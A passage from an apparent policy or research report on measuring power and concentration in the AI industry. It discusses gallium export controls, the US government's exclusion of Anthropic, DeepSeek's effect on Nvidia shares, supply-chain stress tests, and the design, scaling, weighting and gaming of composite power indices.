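A higher price shows that gallium had become scarcer for foreign buyers, but not how deep the shock was. A company with a large stock of gallium may have carried on as before while the price tripled. To measure the depth of the shock, we would need to know how many chips manufacturers failed to make.

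Production did not spread to other countries in response, at least at first. China's share was about 97 per cent in 2020, judging by an HHI of 9,401, and rose to about 99 per cent by 2025 because the last producers outside China stopped. Higher prices give other countries a reason to build refineries, but construction takes years. Investors also risk China lifting its restrictions and bringing the price down before a new refinery has paid for itself.

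If a country lifts a ban on gallium exports, buyers recover immediately, but the distribution of power hasn't changed because the country can impose the ban again. A better sign of lasting recovery would be how much gallium buyers could get from elsewhere within six months.

### Anthropic and the US Department of War

In February 2026 the US government cut off Anthropic, an American AI developer. Anthropic's contract terms barred the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons, but the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports that after negotiations broke down, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the secretary of war, Pete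 Hegseth, declared the company a supply chain risk. Military contractors had to end their commercial ties with it.

The courts then disagreed about whether this was lawful:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February | The government orders agencies and contractors to stop using Claude |
| 3 March | Hegseth makes a formal determination under two separate laws |
| 26 March | A federal district court in California grants Anthropic a preliminary injunction |
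| 27 August | The same court rules largely in Anthropic's favour |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington upholds the exclusion under the other law |

The California judge, Rita Lin, found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism. But a month later, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

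The two laws have different tests, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The California court thought the law it applied required a bad motive by the supplier, and found none. The appeals court held that the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, required only a reasonable concern about risk. It accepted the department's fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during a military operation and that people might die as a result. One judge dissented, arguing that the Act also required malicious intent. Steptoe expected the department to press contractors further to remove Anthropic's products.

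Anthropic went to court rather than give up its restrictions, and waited six months for the California judgment. By then its customers had had time to move to other developers, so even a complete victory might not have brought them back. A contractor that had rebuilt its software around another model would have had to pay to switch back, without knowing how the next court would rule.

The exclusion had no visible effect on Anthropic's overall market share, and the company overtook OpenAI in revenue during the dispute. Its contract with the department was worth up to $200 million, or about 0.25 per cent of its annualised revenue of $81 billion in October 2026. In defence work, however, it may have lost nearly all its share. If four developers had shared that work equally and the government had excluded one, the HHI would have risen from 2,500 to 3,333 once the other three had divided its work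 equally. That large increase in concentration would barely affect the national totals.

The case is also evidence that each side had power over the other. Anthropic could refuse certain uses of Claude, which is why the department regarded it as unreliable. The department could cut Anthropic off from both its own offices and its contractors. A contractor might find the department much harder to replace than Claude, so the government had power over Anthropic's customers that did not come from owning any AI.

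### DeepSeek and the price of Nvidia's shares

DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 was a shock that increased the supply of capable models. Anyone could download R1, and it seemed to have needed far less compute than its rivals. Investors worried that developers would need fewer chips, and on 27 January Nvidia's share price fell by about 17 per cent.

A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn in future. Suppose a company will be worth 100 if demand for its chips holds up and 50 if demand halves. If investors put the chance of the bad outcome at 10 per cent, they value the company at 95. If a news report leads them to raise that chance to 40 per cent, they value it at 80. The share price falls by about 16 per cent, although the company's factories, contracts and customers have not changed.

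DeepSeek's release gave users another strong model to choose from, which Nvidia's share price does not measure. It did not take chips away from Nvidia's customers or immediately reduce anyone's dependence on Nvidia's software. Ownership of compute did not become more equal either. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest owners had a bigger share at the end of 2025 than in early 2024.

Share prices can still help researchers estimate the damage from a shock. Barrot and Sauvagnat studied 1,082 cases in which a disaster hit a company's supplier but not the company itself. They estimated how each company's shares normally moved with the market and subtracted that movement from the actual change. The disruption lowered the companies' share prices by about 1 per cent. Unrelated news about individual companies tends to average out over so many cases, but a single fall, like Nvidia's, may be partly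 due to other news or to panic.

Even a well-measured change in share price doesn't show whether power has shifted. If a fire destroys a rival's factory, the surviving company's shares may rise because it will sell more, because it can now dictate terms, or both. Prices are even less useful for studying governments, which have no shares.

### What a few cases can show

The three AI cases involve different kinds of loss, so they can't be averaged.

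| | Gallium controls | Anthropic's exclusion | DeepSeek's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was lost? | Exports from the main producer | Claude, for a department and its contractors | Some investors' confidence in chip demand |
| Who could substitute? | New refineries, after some years | Other developers, at a cost | No substitute needed |
| How long did it last? | Licensing from 2023, a ban from 2024 | From February 2026, with the exclusion upheld in September | The fall took one day |
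| Did shares return? | China's share was about 99% in 2025 | Company-wide share rose, defence share unclear | Ownership of compute became more concentrated |

Even a series of similar shocks would have to be long to be reassuring. Suppose AI went through five independent shocks of the same kind and none left the market more concentrated. If each shock had a probability *p* of causing lasting concentration, the chance of five good outcomes would be (1 − p)⁵. This is about 5 per cent when *p* is 0.45, so five good outcomes would rule out only a risk above about 45 per cent per shock, at 95 per cent confidence. Ruling out a risk above 1 per cent with the same confidence would take about 300 good outcomes.

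The shocks we observe are not a random sample. An earthquake strikes whoever is nearby, but a government chooses the target and timing of a ban. It may choose a target because it is unusually dependent, and the ban will then do more damage than a random one would. A company can also choose when to stop, as OpenAI did when it paused training in 2026, and will probably avoid the moment when stopping would hurt most. Shocks that firms absorb easily may also go unreported.

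### Stress tests

In a stress test, researchers model the loss of a supplier or a whole country and estimate what would happen. This lets them study shocks that have never occurred and repeat the same test every year.

Suppose four cloud firms have capacities of 40, 30, 20 and 10 units, and each sells 80 per cent of its capacity. Total sales are 80 units, and the HHI is 3,000. The test removes one firm, moves its customers to the spare capacity of the others, and calculates how much demand goes unmet and each remaining firm's share of sales.

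| Removed on paper | Sales to replace | Sales replaced | Unmet demand | HHI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm with 30 units | 24 | 14 | 12.5% | 4,286 |
| The same firm, if only a quarter of its customers can switch | 24 | 6 | 22.5% | 4,286 |
| The country where the two largest firms are based | 56 | 6 | 62.5% | 5,556 |

In the second row, the displaced customers go to the other firms in proportion to each firm's spare capacity. Unmet demand is almost twice as high as in the first row, but the HHI is the same, so the test has to include both measures. The third row shows the danger of testing only one firm at a time, since each firm might seem replaceable even though one government could shut down two of them together.

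Carvalho and colleagues similarly combined their model with Japan's official maps of earthquake risk to estimate the effect of an earthquake in Tokai, a manufacturing centre. They estimated a more than 50 per cent chance over 30 years of an earthquake there that would reduce growth by 0.48 percentage points, and a more than 10 per cent chance of one that could reduce it by 2.17 points. The larger reduction would far exceed that caused by the 2011 earthquake because so many supply chains run through Tokai.

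An equivalent test for AI would need the same kinds of information. The best public map of the industry is the network that Cen and colleagues built. Researchers could use it to find every actor downstream of a supplier and so decide which suppliers to test. But the network does not record how much each supplier provides, so a developer that gets 2 per cent of its compute from a cloud firm looks the same as one that gets all of it there. The network is also incomplete, so a test could easily miss a small chemical supplier that several chipmakers need.

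A regulator would therefore have to collect some data directly from companies:

- how much each customer buys from each supplier, and under which contracts
- how much spare capacity each supplier has, and how soon it could add more
- how many weeks of chips, parts or materials each customer keeps in stock
- how long customers would need to switch, based on actual trials where possible
- which governments could order each supplier to stop.

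The calculation also has to account for circular investment. Cen and colleagues describe one company investing in a second, which invests in a third, which invests in the first. If the third company loses its customers, the first may lose some of that funding and have less to spend on the second. A test that only followed products downstream would miss these losses.

Assumptions about behaviour are harder to check than data on capacity. The firms that survive a shock might serve every displaced customer, keep their spare capacity for their own models, or take on only customers who sign long contracts. These choices could greatly affect who ends up with power, even if they have little effect on total service. A regulator can run the test under each assumption, publish the range of results, and compare its forecasts with what happens in real shocks. If the regulator predicted that contractors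 would need a year to replace Claude and most did it in two months, it would have to shorten the switching times in its next test.

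## Combining indicators into one index

A composite index turns several indicators into one number. An index of power over AI might combine the concentration of chip ownership, how hard suppliers are to replace, and how quickly developers report incidents. Composites are common in other fields. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2008) cites a 2006 review that found more than 160 of them.

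### The case for and against a single number

Most people find one number easier to understand than twenty. A single score attracts press coverage, lets readers compare actors or years, and can put pressure on those who do badly. In 2024, developers reporting to the Foundation Model Transparency Index disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators each.

The main objection to composite indices is that their weights are arbitrary. A good overall score can also hide a serious failing in one area, and index makers may leave out whatever is hard to measure. The OECD handbook leaves the dispute open. It compares composites to mathematical models, which depend more on the modeller's craft than on universal rules, and says a composite should be judged by whether it suits its purpose and whether other experts accept it.

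Power is particularly difficult to reduce to one number because different kinds of power have no common unit. The HHI avoids this problem by combining shares of the same total. Suppose one company could delay three AI developers by a year, and another could slightly change the political opinions of 100 million chatbot users. To add the two together, someone has to decide how many changed opinions equal a year's delay. Dahl objected to measuring power on a single scale for this reason.

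### The AI Power Disparity Index

*The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to design a composite index of power over AI. They accept that no single number can describe an actor's total power over everybody else. Their index would instead start with pairs of actors and describe one actor's power over the other in six dimensions. The last column uses the example of the cloud firm that threatens a software company unable to switch suppliers.

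| Dimension | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bases | Resources A can draw on | Chips and data centres |
| Means | How A uses them to influence B | A threat to end the service |
| Scope | Which of B's actions A can affect | Whether B sells a competing product |
| Degree | How much A changes the probability of that action | 0.85 |
| Cost to A | What it costs A to influence B | Lost rent if A has to carry out the threat |
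| Cost to B | What the attempt costs B | Lost sales of the competing product |

Kim and colleagues define the last dimension as B's cost of complying in one place and as B's cost of refusing in another. A higher cost of refusing gives A more power, while a higher cost of complying gives A less, so an index needs both. If refusing would cost the software company 5 million dollars and complying would cost it 1 million, it will probably comply. If complying would cost 8 million instead, it will probably refuse.

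The design begins with four groups of actors. Academia trains AI researchers and evaluates systems. Civil society, meaning the public and its organisations, supplies data and can campaign or sue. The technology sector has money, compute and models, which it can use to hire academics or lobby legislators. Governments regulate and buy AI.

Each of the four groups can have power over the other three, which makes 12 relations and, with six dimensions each, 72 entries. Kim and colleagues suggest the final version might divide the technology sector into ten actors. There would then be 156 relations and 936 entries, many of them about private dealings. But an index with only four groups could miss the concentration of power within the technology sector, because the sector would still have the same chips, money and models if one company bought all its rivals.

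To settle the details, Kim and colleagues propose a Delphi process, in which experts answer questions anonymously over repeated rounds. Saeri and colleagues used the same method to rate AI risks. The organisers would first recruit experts through their own contacts, then look for anyone they had missed, such as staff of small companies. In the first round, the experts would answer open-ended questions about what the index should capture. In later rounds they would choose the actors, dimensions, indicators and data sources, and decide who should publish the results. The process would end when their answers stopped changing.

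Anonymity matters here because the participants have power over one another. An academic whose laboratory depends on a company's grant might not contradict that company's representative in a meeting. Even if answers stay stable between rounds, they may be wrong, and participants may still disagree. If company staff think regulators have too much power and regulators think they have too little, each group could repeat its own answers in every round.

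The finished index would consist of a profile of each actor, a set of numbers for each pair of actors, and a written report. Kim and colleagues want some disparities to remain, since governments, for example, should have more power than companies to make law. Their paper describes a design but contains no scores, and no working version seems to have appeared by December 2026.

### The AI Pluralism Index

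Mushkani's AI Pluralism Index does have scores, but it covers a narrower subject, the influence that affected people have over AI. Its four areas are accountability, participation in governance, inclusivity and diversity, and transparency.

One participation indicator directly concerns the concentration of power. It gives a developer credit for rules that limit the developer's hold over others, such as non-exclusive licences, neutral criteria for access to its models, guarantees that customers can take their data elsewhere, and limits on exclusive partnerships. These rules affect how easily customers can leave. The developer's share of chips or users does not affect its score.

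Most of the pilot scores are low and close together on a scale from 0 to 1. Stability AI, Mistral and Google DeepMind came after OpenAI and Anthropic, with scores between 0.15 and 0.17. Meta, Alibaba Cloud, the research group EleutherAI and UNICEF's innovation office all scored about 0.14. Meta has far more compute than EleutherAI, so these scores can't be read as a ranking of power.

Each score is also an average of only the indicators for which coders found evidence, typically about 18 per cent of the total. At that coverage, Mushkani's bounds for a developer scoring 0.14 run from about 0.03 to 0.85. He suggests that buyers use the index as a checklist and ask sellers for the underlying documents, which seems more useful than comparing scores of 0.14 and 0.17.

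### Choosing indicators and filling gaps

The choice of indicators can determine an index's result before anyone sets weights. If an index has nine indicators of how widely compute is distributed and one of outside checks, a simple average of all ten gives distribution 90 per cent of the weight. Several of the nine may also measure nearly the same thing, as the HHI of chip owners and the share of the five largest owners do. Mushkani reduces this problem by averaging the indicators within each of the four parts before combining the parts.

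Changing an index's indicators makes its trends harder to interpret. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2024*, by Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, presents a Stanford University tool that compares countries' AI activity. The tool's 2025 release used a smaller, revised set of indicators, so a country could have moved up or down without doing anything differently. Publishing one year's results with both sets of indicators would show how much of the change came from the revision.

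An index also needs a rule for missing data. Replacing a missing value with the average is reasonable if the gaps are random, but AI companies choose what to disclose. Suppose four developers disclose security test results that average 70, and a fifth hides a result of 20. Giving the fifth developer 70 would reward it for secrecy, but scoring every undisclosed result as 0 would be too harsh on a developer whose good result was confidential. Calculating the score both ways at least shows how much it depends on the missing value.

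A score can change depending on whether coders record missing evidence as zero or as unknown. Mushkani's general rubric gives 0 when there is no verifiable document, while his formulas treat unknown evidence as missing. Suppose a developer averages 0.5 on four indicators, and coders find nothing for six others. Recording the six as unknown gives a score of 0.5 with a possible range of 0.2 to 0.8, while recording them as zeros gives a score of exactly 0.2. Coders therefore need a clear rule for telling an absent practice from an undocumented one.

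Scores can also depend on how thoroughly researchers search for disclosures. For six companies that did not submit reports in 2025, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* used an AI agent to find disclosures the researchers might have overlooked. Without the agent, these companies might have scored lower.

### Scales and weights

Indicators with different units need a common scale before anyone can combine them. One of the methods in the OECD handbook, min-max scaling, gives the worst observed value 0 and the best 100. For an indicator where lower is better, such as the HHI, the formula is

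score = 100 × (highest value − value) / (highest value − lowest value)

Another option is to use fixed end points, here HHIs of 0 and 10,000. In the invented example below, concentration rises slightly while checks improve, and the index is the average of the two scores.

| Year | HHI | Checks score | Index with min-max scaling | Index with fixed scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,300 | 40 | 70 | 63.5 |
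| 2 | 1,400 | 45 | 47.5 | 65.5 |
| 3 | 1,500 | 50 | 25 | 67.5 |

The same data can show a collapse or a steady improvement, depending on how the indicators are scaled. Min-max scaling stretches a difference of 200 HHI points across the whole scale, although such a difference would hardly matter to a customer choosing a supplier. It also changes past scores when new data are added. If the HHI rose to 1,700 in the fourth year, the concentration score for the third year would change from 0 to 50. Fixed scaling avoids both problems, but it can make a serious change look small.

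For things that can be counted, such as the languages a product supports, Mushkani uses logarithms:

score = log(1 + count) / log(1 + reference count), up to a maximum of 1

The reference is the 95th percentile, which only about one developer in twenty exceeds. If the reference is 50 languages, a developer scores 0.59 for its first 9 languages and only 0.18 more for the next 10. These shrinking gains limit how much a developer can raise its score by inflating a count. But if a later edition used a reference of 100, the score of a developer with 9 languages would fall to 0.50 even if its count stayed the same.

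The weights then determine how much each scaled indicator counts. Suppose system A scores 90 for distribution and 10 for checks, and system B scores 50 for both. If the two indicators have equal weight, both systems average 50. If distribution has 60 per cent of the weight, A leads by 58 to 50, and if it has 40 per cent, B leads by 50 to 42.

The OECD handbook lists several ways to choose weights. In a budget allocation, experts divide a fixed number of points among the indicators. Pollsters can ask the public instead. Statistical methods such as principal components analysis derive weights from how the indicators vary together, but correlation does not show how much an indicator matters for power. The "benefit of the doubt" method gives each actor the weights that make its score as high as possible relative to the others. A and B would both get the top score under this method, because each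 is the best on at least one indicator.

Every method requires judgement, so it makes sense to repeat the calculation with different choices. Two scales, three sets of weights and three ways of combining scores give 18 versions of an index. If A ranks above B in 17 of them, the order is fairly secure, but if A ranks above B in only 10, the order depends mainly on the index maker's preferences.

### Whether wide ownership can make up for missing checks

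An ordinary average lets a high score in one area make up for a low score in another. The geometric mean, which for two scores is the square root of their product, only partly allows this. A third option is to use the lowest score as the index.

| System | Distribution | Checks | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
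| C | 90 | 40 | 65 | 60 | 40 |

A and B have the same average, although A has almost no checks. B's geometric mean is much higher. The geometric mean also rises more when the weaker area improves. Raising A's checks score by one point adds about 1.5 to its geometric mean, while raising its distribution score by one point adds less than 0.2. Either change would add 0.5 to the average.

If wider ownership cannot make up for a missing check at all, the overall score should be the lowest area score. The geometric mean still allows some compensation, since C scores higher than B on it despite having weaker checks. But under the lowest-score rule, A's overall score would stay at 10 even if its distribution score fell from 90 to 20, so the index would not show a large increase in concentration. A minimum for each area avoids this. The index maker could require at least 40 for checks, refuse to give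 an overall score to any system below that level, and average the scores of the others. Mushkani recommends that buyers set minimums like this for the overall score, each of the four parts, and the share of indicators with evidence.

These choices also interact. Min-max scaling always gives the worst actor in an area a score of 0, so that actor's geometric mean across areas is also 0. An actor with quite good checks would therefore score 0 overall if every other actor's checks were slightly better.

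### What the study of national power suggests

Political scientists have combined indicators of state power for decades. Their most widely used measure, the Composite Index of National Capability, came from the same research project as Singer, Bremer and Stuckey's study of great powers and war. It averages a state's shares of six world totals: population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military spending and military personnel. A state with 20 per cent of the world's population, 10 per cent of its urban population, 15 per cent of its military personnel and 5 per cent of each of the other three totals would score 10 per cent.

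In the 2018 article *The Power of Nations*, Beckley argues that gross resources like these are misleading because they ignore a country's liabilities. A large population produces goods and supplies soldiers, but the state also has to feed, police and protect it. Beckley wants to subtract such costs and measure net resources. As a rough substitute, he multiplies a country's GDP by its GDP per person.

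Suppose one country has a GDP of 100 and a population of 10, and another has a GDP of 80 and a population of 2. Beckley's measure multiplies GDP by GDP per capita, so the first country scores 100 × 10 = 1,000 and the second scores 80 × 40 = 3,200, despite its smaller economy. China's loss to Britain in the First Opium War is a historical example, since China had a much larger population and economy.

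Beckley found that net resources predicted the outcomes of disputes and wars involving great powers over the past 200 years better than gross resources did. He also put his net measure into the statistical models of recent studies in leading journals, and most of the models then fitted their data better. A better fit is weaker evidence than predicting new cases, because a model can fit existing data well and still forecast badly. His measure covers only resources, so it leaves out whether a state can use them against a particular opponent.

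The distinction between gross and net resources also applies to compute. If an owner has 100 units of compute but has promised 90 to customers or needs them for its own products, it has 10 left to offer, withhold or move to a new project. A second owner with 40 units, 10 of them committed, has 30 left. An index of chip ownership would rank the first owner far ahead, even though the second has more uncommitted compute.

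Beckley's method is harder to apply to AI because it is less clear what outcome an index of power should predict. California's grid operator could compare its measure of pivotal suppliers with electricity prices. For AI, one option is to predict the results of disputes, such as whether a customer accepts new terms after a supplier threatens to cut it off, or whether a developer changes a policy that a government opposes. Researchers would have to decide in advance what counts as winning, and calculate the index before each dispute, since experts might otherwise rate a company as powerful because it had just won.

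Such a test would need many cases. Someone who guessed the winners of 20 disputes by tossing a coin would get at least 14 right about 6 per cent of the time, so 14 correct predictions would be only modest evidence for an index. Many AI disputes also end in private settlements, and the most dependent customers may give in before a dispute becomes visible. Public cases would therefore tend to involve customers who were able to resist. Researchers could partly correct for this by asking a random sample of customers which terms they had accepted and why.

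### Separate alarms and published targets

A regulator could publish a dashboard instead of one score, with a separate alarm level for each indicator. The levels below are illustrations. The first comes from American merger control and the second from the California grid operator's proposal.

| Indicator | Alarm level | What the regulator would do |
|---|---|---|
| HHI of compute owners | Above 1,800 | Find out who is gaining and why |
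| Residual supply index for rented compute | Below 1.1 | Examine spare capacity and contracts |
| Time taken to tell victims of an incident | More than 7 days | Audit the developer's records |
| Unmet demand if a supplier disappears | More than 10% | Ask customers about stocks and alternatives |

Reporting each indicator separately, with its own alarm, prevents a high score on one from hiding a failure on another. Each alarm also points to a particular response, whereas a regulator who sees a composite index fall from 62 to 57 must still work out which indicator caused the fall.

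A dashboard needs judgement too, because someone has to set the level at which each indicator raises an alarm. If the levels are too sensitive, there will be many false alarms, and officials might start to ignore them. With ten independent indicators, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. The regulator could require two readings in a row past the level before acting, but it would then react later. Advocates can also quote only the indicator that supports their case, which is harder to do with a single number.

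Once a score or alarm level has consequences, companies have a reason to improve the number without changing what it is supposed to measure, a problem economists call Goodhart's law. For example, if four companies own 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of compute, the HHI is 3,000. If the largest moves half of its chips to a subsidiary and the regulator counts the subsidiary as a separate owner, the HHI falls to 2,200, even though the same managers still control those chips.

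Developers can game measures of accountability in similar ways. Mushkani acknowledges that a developer could publish documents describing procedures it does not follow. He gives extra credit for independent audits, which makes this less rewarding. His index also does not penalise developers for disclosing incidents, because that would give them a reason to hide incidents.

A composite index also gives companies a reason to raise their score in the cheapest way. Suppose a company can gain 10 points either by publishing more documents, for $1 million, or by giving an outside body the power to stop its releases, which might cost it $100 million in delayed sales. If both count equally towards an average, the company will publish the documents. Setting a separate minimum score for outside checks would prevent it from making up for weak checks by publishing more.

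Regulators can make gaming the index harder by grouping subsidiaries with their parent companies and checking random samples of what companies report. They could also change some indicators every year without notice, so companies could not prepare. But unannounced changes would interrupt the data series used to track trends, and companies could reasonably object to being judged by rules they had not seen. One compromise is to keep a fixed core of indicators for comparing years and use the changing ones only to decide which companies to inspect.
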